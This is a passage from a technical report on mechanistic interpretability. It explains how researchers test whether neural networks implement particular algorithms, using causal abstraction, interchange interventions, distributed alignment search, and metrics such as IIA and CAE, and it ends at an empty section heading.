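McCracken and colleagues compare their shared method to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They place the method at Marr's computational level, but it seems to fit better at the algorithmic level, because a lookup table of all $n^2$ answers would compute the same function without using frequencies. They also extend the idea to networks trained on other group operations, for which researchers have proposed rival accounts.

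### Comparing networks without a summary

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for "same method" that doesn't depend on first finding the right summary. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test two networks, they first make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. A variant should therefore still use the original's method. They then ask whether a network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other with less error. If the two networks use the same method, each answer should come up about half the time. In $k$ rounds with two comparisons each, let $s$ be the number of times a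 network is closer to its own variant. The score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{k} - 1\right|$$

A score of 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the networks, and 0 means it always distinguishes them. If a network is closer to its own variant in 15 of 20 comparisons, the score is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and two that count or look for duplicates, and made 100 networks from each. Pairs of networks from the same program had high congruity. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a non-sorting network averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

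They also tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on naming the indirect object. Earlier studies had found that each family uses a consistent circuit but that the two circuits differ. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

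Middling scores are harder to interpret. GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction scored 0.48 when compared with its labelling of parts of speech, slightly higher than the score for two different ways of sorting a list. A high score also doesn't identify the shared method.

The test also requires choosing a level, which an analyst does by deciding which changes to a network count as harmless. Sun and Toneva prove that some such choice is necessary. Every network has a trivial description with a single step, from input to output. If matching descriptions at any level were enough, any two networks with the same outputs would share an algorithm, even if one used a lookup table and the other a clock. If descriptions instead had to specify every internal value, only networks that compute identical values at every step could match. Asking whether two networks use the same algorithm is therefore useful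 only once someone has chosen a level between these extremes.

### Heuristics or trigonometry in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, so there is less reason to expect a neat method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models have no such method. They found circuits for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, the circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.96 on questions the model answered correctly. In the middle and late layers, the circuits needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

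Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One fired on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raised the scores of answers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a list of such patterns, counting a match when the overlap exceeded 60%. They called the model's method a "bag of heuristics", in which many unrelated rules each nudge the model towards the right answer.

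A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about three similar models, two of which were also in the earlier study. They found that the models represent a number $a$ as a generalised helix, which combines the number's size with its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To test this in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, they replaced the activations for a number with the fitted helix. This raised the score of the right sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. The later MLPs appeared to build a helix for $a + b$ and read the answer from it, so the researchers concluded that the models use the clock.

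Kantamneni and Tegmark have stronger evidence for the helix than for the clock. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the one for $a + b$, and only hypothesise that it uses the trigonometric identities. They also say that the clock may be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama. The helix recovered much less of the effect when the task was to multiply by 1.5 (5.16 out of 7.86).

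Neither summary covers the models' mistakes. GPT-J got 19.5% of the additions wrong, but both teams ran their causal experiments only on questions that the models had answered correctly. "The model adds by trigonometry" may therefore be accurate for the correct answers without explaining the wrong ones.

The most detailed evidence so far comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months in a circle, it is therefore false to summarize its computation as moving six steps around that circle.

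To show this, the researchers copied the part of the activations that holds the result from a month question into an ordinary addition. The model then output 14, or sometimes 114, and similar swaps worked in more than 60% of cases. The month circle was present when the model read "August" but absent where it did the addition. This more detailed account also helps explain some errors. On month questions the model got wrong, the copied activations still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

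Twenty-eight neurons in one layer do most of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group jointly indicate the sum's remainder when divided by that period. For 18 + 4, the groups for 2, 5, 10 and 20 indicate 0, 2, 2 and 2, the correct remainders for 22. On its own, one of the 28 looks like a typical heuristic, because it fires when both numbers are even.

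The two summaries now seem to describe addition in this model at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues were right that single neurons follow simple patterns, but "bag" understates how much the neurons work together. Trigonometry describes groups of neurons better, though the exact clock algorithm remains unproven. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive one number through each of two inputs and multiply the results, which resembles the products in the clock's identities, whereas on ordinary addition, both inputs to every neuron mix the two numbers.

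These findings do not settle how language models do arithmetic in general. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and did not work out how it converts sums to months. Even for addition, a summary may need to change when the numbers get longer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found that in three-digit sums, the internal direction for a digit rotates with the context, so an edit that works in one context fails in another unless researchers rotate the edit to match.

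Results differ on other tasks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested how well candidate summaries, including the correct rule, predicted the models' answers and their responses to interventions. Heuristics predicted best. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compared 12 language models with known algorithms for predicting the output of hidden Markov models, and found that no single algorithm matched them in every setting.

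## Causal abstraction and when a description is true of a network

Both sides in the dispute over arithmetic tested their descriptions by changing activations and observing what the model did next. Causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. Roughly, a description is true of a network if changing part of the description has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Causal abstraction is a relation that circuits, programs and automata can all have to a network, rather than another kind of description.

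### Causal models and interventions

The definition requires both the network and the description to be expressed as causal models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Running a model $M$ means computing its variables in order, and $\text{Run}(M)$ is the resulting list of all their values.

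Their main example is a small model $H$ with four inputs, which can each be 0 or 1:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The square brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The model compares the two members of each pair, then checks whether both comparisons gave the same result. Psychologists use a version of this task with pictures to test whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations.

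An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set $B_2$ to 1, it no longer depends on $A_3$ and $A_4$, and $C$ indicates whether $A_1$ equals $A_2$. We write $M_i$ for the model after an intervention $i$. Giving the model an input is also an intervention, on the four variables that don't depend on any others.

A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and the weights determine their mechanisms.

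### When the two models match

Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the description. Two maps link them: $\tau$ translates the values in $L$ into values for $H$, and $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. Together they form an exact transformation if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the description. The maps need not translate every state of the network, but they must reach every value and every intervention in the chosen set for $H$. Otherwise a description could contain variables that correspond to nothing in the network.

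Constructive abstraction is a stricter version in which each variable in $H$ has its own group of variables in $L$, the groups don't overlap, and an alignment map for each group converts its activations into a value of the corresponding variable in $H$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that every alignment of this kind breaks down into three steps: drop some variables, merge each remaining group into one variable, and merge values that the description treats as the same. Constructive abstraction therefore combines the subset and quotient approaches from the start of the report.

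Even this version does not require each mechanism in $H$ to have its own counterpart in the network. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stronger relation that does, but they leave open how often it holds.

### A network with four inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote down the weights of a small network that has $H$ as a constructive abstraction. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, its first layer is

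$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The second layer is

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2), \quad g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \quad g_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4)$$

and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$$

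An output of zero means "same relation", and anything above zero means "different relation".

The alignment matches each $A_i$ with $x_i$, $B_1$ with the pair $h_1, h_2$, $B_2$ with the pair $h_3, h_4$, and $C$ with $y$. $B_1$ is 1 if $h_1 = h_2$, and $B_2$ is 1 if $h_3 = h_4$. The four units of the second layer match nothing in $H$.

To see why this works, let $a = |x_1 - x_2|$ and $b = |x_3 - x_4|$. At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is above zero, so they add up to $a$. Likewise, $h_3$ and $h_4$ add up to $b$. The whole network then reduces to

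$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a - b| - 0.99(a + b)\big)$$

If the inputs are 0 or 1, there are only four cases:

| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | Network's answer | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Same | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Different | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Different | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Same | 1 |

The first layer affects the output only through $a$ and $b$, so the table also covers every intervention that sets a pair of units to values they could take together on some input. The alignment map has to leave other values undefined. For instance, no input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both 5, and if we set them to 5, the next layer reacts as if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differed by 10.

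The picture changes if the inputs can be any real numbers. When exactly one pair is equal, the network is still right, because $y$ is 0.01 times the other difference. When both pairs are unequal and $a$ is the larger difference, the network correctly answers "same" only if

$$a - b \le 0.99(a + b), \quad \text{that is,} \quad a \le 199\,b$$

The input (200, 0, 1, 0) violates this condition. It gives $a = 200$ and $b = 1$, so $y = 199 - 198.99 = 0.01$ and the network outputs "different", although both pairs are unequal. Changing the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the limit from 199 to 1,999 but not remove it. A weight of exactly 1 would make the network output "same" for every input. The description is therefore exactly true on one scope but not on a larger one, which matters for any guarantee based on it.

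### One interchange intervention by hand

In an interchange intervention, the analyst patches the network as in a circuit search, but also makes the matching swap in the description and compares the two outputs. The base is the input being run, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement values. Here the base is (1, 1, 1, 0), the source is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the intervention replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$, which stand for $B_1$.

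| | Base | Source | Base with $h_1, h_2$ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Second layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| $y$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | Different | Different | Same |
| $B_1$, $B_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $C$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network outputs "same", as the description predicts. This is fairly convincing evidence because neither input produces that answer by itself, so the intervention can't have just copied the source's output.

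Interchange interventions can also expose errors that ordinary tests on the same inputs miss. The network answers both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (300, 0, 300, 0) correctly. Suppose we run it on the first input and copy in $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the second. Then $a = 300$ and $b = 1$, and the network answers "different", but the description predicts "same".

### Recasting programs and automata

A circuit is easy to treat as a causal model, since its variables are components of the network. A program takes slightly more work, because each assignment has to become a variable and the expression on its right-hand side has to become that variable's mechanism. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a five-line program that decides whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word.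 One variable records whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". Another records whether the sentences contain "not", which reverses the answer. Changing the second variable by hand should therefore flip the output.

A causal model of a program with a loop needs a separate variable for every step. *Causal Abstraction* uses the example of bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items and needs infinitely many variables if the list can have any length. Dropping the individual comparisons leaves a model with one row of variables per pass through the list. Merging the passes then leaves only the unsorted list and the sorted one. The same program therefore has several causal models, and a network that sorts correctly may match only the least detailed one.

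For an automaton, we can use one variable for the state after each symbol, with the transition function as its mechanism: $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, x_t)$. Similarly, for a Turing machine, the variables are the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at a chosen symbol.

Recasting an automaton in this way can make a correct description incorrect. The six-state machine for the bracket task predicts that changing the state after the third symbol will also change the set of legal symbols at later positions. Suppose we align each state with the activations at its own position. The bracket network has only one layer, and its heads read only the starting vectors, which hold a symbol and its position. Nothing the network computes at the third position reaches the fourth, so the prediction fails, and the machine is not a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment. The counting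 program doesn't have this problem because it recomputes the shares at every position.

### Searching for variables in a trained network

In the four-input network, each variable had its own units. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement, as a second example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrates. A network with two hidden units computes "$p$ and $q$":

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

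The network answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is right for all four inputs. Suppose $h_1$ stands for $p$. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's $p$ with the source's should change the answer to "yes". But $h_1$ from the source is 0.60 and $h_2$ from the base is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer stays "no".

The network does contain $p$ and $q$, but in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo this rotation on the two activations, swap the first coordinate and then reapply the rotation, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "yes".

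Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically. The analyst first proposes a description and chooses a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable. DAS then performs many interchange interventions of the form

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps only the chosen coordinates. Training adjusts $R$ so that the network's output after the swap matches the description's prediction. The network's weights and the description both stay fixed throughout. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

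Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on networks trained to compare two pairs. The table gives results for the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Description | Share of interventions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The layer holds both comparisons, $B_1$ and $B_2$ | 1.00 |
| The layer holds $B_1$ only | 0.90 |
| The layer holds the identity of the first object | 0.52 |
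| Both comparisons, but stored in separate groups of neurons (best found by exhaustive search) | 0.60 |

All these descriptions give the right answer to every question, so ordinary testing could not have distinguished them. However, the scores were measured on the same data used to train the rotations, and each is the best of three attempts.

An alignment with a perfect score can still mislead. The researchers also applied the five-line program to BERT, an early language model from Google, and found an alignment that scored 1.00. But the activations that seemed to record whether one word implied the other could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word (0.98). The model was apparently storing the two words separately and had not yet compared them. A similar split in the pairs network scored only 0.51, so that network does seem to store the comparison itself.

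DAS can also find alignments in untrained networks. It did no better than chance when these networks had few hidden units, but its score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Rotations are a fairly restrictive kind of map, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any invertible function in place of the rotation. If there are no limits on the function, almost any algorithm can fit almost any network.

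Scores on fresh data are therefore more informative, and they can be very low. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in two checkpoints of a language model doing four-digit addition. On new problems, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one checkpoint and 12.5% in the other. The models may still have an internal carry, since the search covered only rotations at selected places.

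### What a score of 0.9 means

The scores above are interchange intervention accuracies, or IIAs. For $n$ interventions,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \big[\,\text{translated output of } L_i = \text{output of } H_{\omega(i)}\,\big]$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is now a standard measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a contest that used it to score methods for locating causal variables. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the description.

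A score of 0.9 means that the description correctly predicted the network's output after 90% of the sampled interventions. It doesn't mean that the description covers 90% of the mechanism or is right about 90% of inputs. The score also has to be compared with the score from swapping activations that have no effect on the output. Such swaps pass the test whenever the base and source inputs give the variable the same value, because the description then predicts no change.

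*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a middling IIA can hide large sets of inputs within which swapping activations nearly always works. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each part is true half the time. DAS found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The researchers then tested pairs of inputs by swapping activations in both directions, and looked for large sets in which nearly every pair passed. They found two, one where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false and one where it was true. Swaps between the two sets often failed.

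This place holds $o_3$, not the answer. The two are the same whenever "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, which is three quarters of the time. A place that held only $o_3$ would score 13/16, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. So the score came from a wrong description that often gives the same result as the right one, not from a correct description with some noise.

Li and colleagues recovered the full structure of the computation by repeating the procedure. They could also rule out "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which gives the same output for every input but computes it in different steps.

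They also applied the method to two ordinary language models. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, read ten short statements about who did what and then answered a question about one of them. They tested the description that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, but the description worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for the six in between. This result is more useful than the poor overall score because it shows where the description holds.

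Their other case is less encouraging. In Llama 3.1 8B, an alignment for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% on new data. The IIA rose to about 98% within groups of cities that share a language, such as English or Spanish. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a high score within a group is weak evidence that the alignment corresponds to anything in the network.

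### Testing the measures themselves

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures such as IIA give better scores to correct descriptions than to incorrect ones. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, they assembled ten systems with accepted high-level descriptions, including a gas of simulated particles, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer compiled with Tracr. They also made incorrect descriptions of each system, then compared more than thirty measures.

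Measures based only on outputs or on correlations did not reliably separate correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Causal measures did better, though some were more reliable than others. IIA detected the errors in only two of six experiments designed to contain subtle ones. It compares only the final outputs, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables. It also does not intervene on parts of the system that the description omits, even if they influence the result.

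The researchers propose a measure called causal abstraction error, or CAE, which detected all six. It replaces the equals sign in the definition of an exact transformation with a distance $D$ and takes the average:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)),\ \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

The interventions can change several variables at once, and some also add random noise to the omitted parts. If a part doesn't matter, the noise should have no effect. Without the noise, CAE detected four of the six errors.

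Before adding noise, an analyst has to distinguish parts of the network that the description treats as irrelevant from intermediate steps. The second layer of the four-input network, for example, matches nothing in the description, but scrambling it would ruin the output because it carries the result forward. Only two of the benchmark's main systems had any irrelevant parts, so most of the evidence for adding noise comes from the specially designed experiments. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE can't prevent someone from passing the test with a contrived alignment map.

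For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an incorrect description. The number needed grows in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of interventions on which the description is wrong. The researchers confirmed this on compiled transformers that rank the items in a list. They used a description that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a way to keep such estimates statistically valid even if the analyst decides when to stop as the results come in.

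A test of this size can easily miss an error in the four-input network. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, except that each pair is equal half the time. Then either $a > 199b$ or $b > 199a$ holds for about one intervention in 600, and the description has an IIA of 99.8%. A test with 30 interventions would find no error about 95% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require about 1,800 interventions.

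## How many descriptions can fit one network

More than one description of a network may pass the tests of causal abstraction. If those descriptions are incompatible, we can't use the tests to determine which one the network really follows. Philosophers argued about an extreme version of this problem long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks.

### An old worry about mappings

Under one early account of computation, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states in the right order. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this account is trivial, because nearly everything computes nearly anything under some mapping.

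For example, the finite-state machine for brackets passes through depths 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 as it reads "a a b b". Suppose a wall gets warmer every minute, and we record its temperature five times. If we map the first and last temperatures to depth 0, the second and fourth to depth 1, and the third to depth 2, the wall has "run" the machine. Anything that passes through five different states would fit equally well, because we chose the mapping to produce the right sequence of depths.

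David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if it divides into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The wall fails this test because no part of it both represents depth and would affect what happens next if altered.

Causal abstraction makes this reply precise, but it lets an analyst re-express a network's activations in new coordinates before grouping them into variables, as DAS does with a rotation. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted coordinate changes, which the analyst must choose. If the class is too broad, the mapping can again perform the computation attributed to the network.

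### A proof that any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves that task, if the alignment map can include any invertible function of a layer's activations. The proof relies on five premises and covers only interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do.

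| Premise | Where it holds | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. | Text, and images with whole-number pixel values | Inputs that can be any real number |
| Every layer gives different inputs different activations. | Transformers with random weights, almost surely, in exact arithmetic | The four-input network from the previous section, whose first layer is the same for (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) |
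| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer. | Most language models in practice | Networks too narrow to give every symbol the top score |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer. | Large networks and short algorithms | A one-layer network and a machine that updates its state 150 times |
| The network solves the task. | Networks that make no errors in scope | The bracket network on long strings |

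The proof builds the map one layer at a time. By the first premise, inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, while a single real coordinate can take uncountably many values. The second premise ensures that the input is still recoverable from these vectors. The map can therefore recode them so that each new coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. Any one coordinate is then enough to look up the value of any variable in any algorithm.

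An interchange intervention takes one coordinate from the source and the rest from the base, creating a mixture that no input produces. The map has to convert this mixture back into ordinary activations, but nothing constrains which ones. By the third premise, every possible answer has activations that lead to it, and inputs produce almost none of them. The map sends the mixture to an unused vector that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

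To "find" a variable for depth in a bracket network, we could swap a coordinate from "a b" into "a a a a" and have the map send the mixture to activations for which the network marks "a" and the end as legal. To "find" a different variable, we would send the same mixture to different activations.

The table shows that the premises don't always hold, but the first four are plausible for a large language model and a short algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they tested. The proof assumes unlimited precision, which no computer has. But a vector of 256 numbers with 32 bits each can take about $10^{2466}$ values, far more than the $2.9 \times 10^{45}$ bracket strings of up to 150 symbols, so a shortage of possible values is unlikely to be the obstacle.

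The fifth premise limits the theorem to descriptions whose outputs match the network's, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network that adds could also count as one that multiplies. Once the outputs match, a perfect alignment with no limits on the map provides no further evidence about how the network computes them. The stronger link described at the start of the report, which also requires the steps in between to correspond, then establishes no more than the weaker one.

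### Alignments for networks that can't do the task

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone can find such a map. To test whether one can be found, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments on comparing two pairs, using an invertible neural network in place of the rotation. They also tried to align Pythia language models with a simple algorithm for naming the indirect object. The algorithm's only variable records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A.

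| Network | Can it do the task? | Interchange intervention accuracy with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained MLP, comparing pairs | Yes, over 99% | Near-perfect in all three layers |
| Untrained MLP, comparing pairs | No | Over 80% |
| Untrained Pythia models, 31 to 410 million weights | No | Near-perfect |
| Trained Pythia models, 31 and 70 million weights | No | The algorithm fits, but less well than before training |
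| Trained Pythia model, 410 million weights | Yes | Near-perfect |

With linear maps, the trained MLP's score dropped sharply in the third layer, so the comparisons seemed easiest to find in earlier layers. This pattern disappeared with non-linear maps, so where the network appeared to store the comparisons depended on the kind of map.

One description, in which a variable holds the identity of the first object, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their non-linear map was too small, because the information does seem to be present in the activations.

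The theorem assumes that the model can do the task, so the results for models that can't do it go beyond the theorem. These results are possible because the score covers only runs in which the experimenter has made a swap. In those runs, the map can push the activations towards the right answer even if the model alone would get the question wrong. Sutter and colleagues note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and may therefore have learned part of the task. When reading such a score, it helps to check how the untouched network performs too.

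The researchers call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, but sufficiently powerful maps find almost any variable in almost any network. The researchers know of no principled way to choose how powerful a map to allow between these extremes.

### Thousands of readings of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that multiple descriptions can fit one network even without powerful maps, using only plain subsets of neurons. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively.

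One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. It then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, requiring every gate's value to follow from the gates before it. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, or 45,543 in total across all 85.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables. They tried just two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm.

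An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have several readings:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 3 - 2(h_1 + h_2)$$

To read a neuron as a gate, we choose a threshold and treat values above it as 1. Each hidden neuron takes three values, so there are two places to put the threshold.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Reading A: $h_1$ is OR, $h_2$ is NAND | Reading B: $h_1$ is AND, $h_2$ is NOR |
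|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The output is 1 when both gates are 1 in reading A, and when both gates are 0 in reading B. Both readings are correct for every input, but they describe the network as taking different steps.

Interventions can separate readings A and B. Mixing values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from different inputs gives six combinations that no single input produces. If we count any $y$ above 0.5 as a 1, reading B predicts the network's answer for all six and reading A for none. For example, $h_1 = 1.5$ with $h_2 = 0.5$ gives $y = -1$, which counts as a 0, but reading A predicts a 1. Many of the 45,543 readings might fail a test like this. But the 159 alignments had already passed one, so interventions can rule out some readings and still leave more than one.

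The number of descriptions also grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, but only up to about four gates.

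These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large one. But a somewhat larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't obviously solve the problem, because a circuit with one more neuron may describe an entirely different method, and one extra neuron is little reason to reject it.

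### Parasite features

If the alignment map is restricted to linear functions, the general proof no longer applies, but errors are still possible. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them look like a single variable, even if the network itself does not connect them. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it.

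Their main example links the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb, a rule that English doesn't have. Suppose one activation is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. A second activation sets the verb, which is "are" if the activation is above zero and "is" otherwise. This second activation is −1 for both subjects because both are singular.

| | First activation | Second activation | Sum |
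|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The man, with the woman's sum | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The alignment map keeps the first activation as one coordinate and uses the sum of the two activations as the other. If we swap the sum from the run on "the woman" into the run on "the man", the second activation has to become 0 − (−1) = 1, and the network outputs "are". Gender now appears to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it.

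Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions are present and the groups of inputs are far enough apart. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found the gender effect in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

Nobody is likely to believe that rule, and the model's ordinary sentences refute it. The second case is more worrying because the description is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and a standard interpretability benchmark includes the hypothesis that such a model has a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map seemed to find it. For instance, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually worked.

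Three further checks suggest that this variable is a parasite:

- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine variable, the grammatical number of a subject, the two directions could be lined up.
- Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
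- The researchers could attach the carry signal to changes other than ten, which a real carry would never cause.

The checks show that a high score on a sensible hypothesis, using a nearly standard method, can come from a pathway that the model barely uses. They don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model could store one in a form that the map can't reach. The deletion test also isn't conclusive by itself, because other parts of the model may compensate for what was deleted, as they did in the GPT-2 circuit.

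### Ways to narrow the choice

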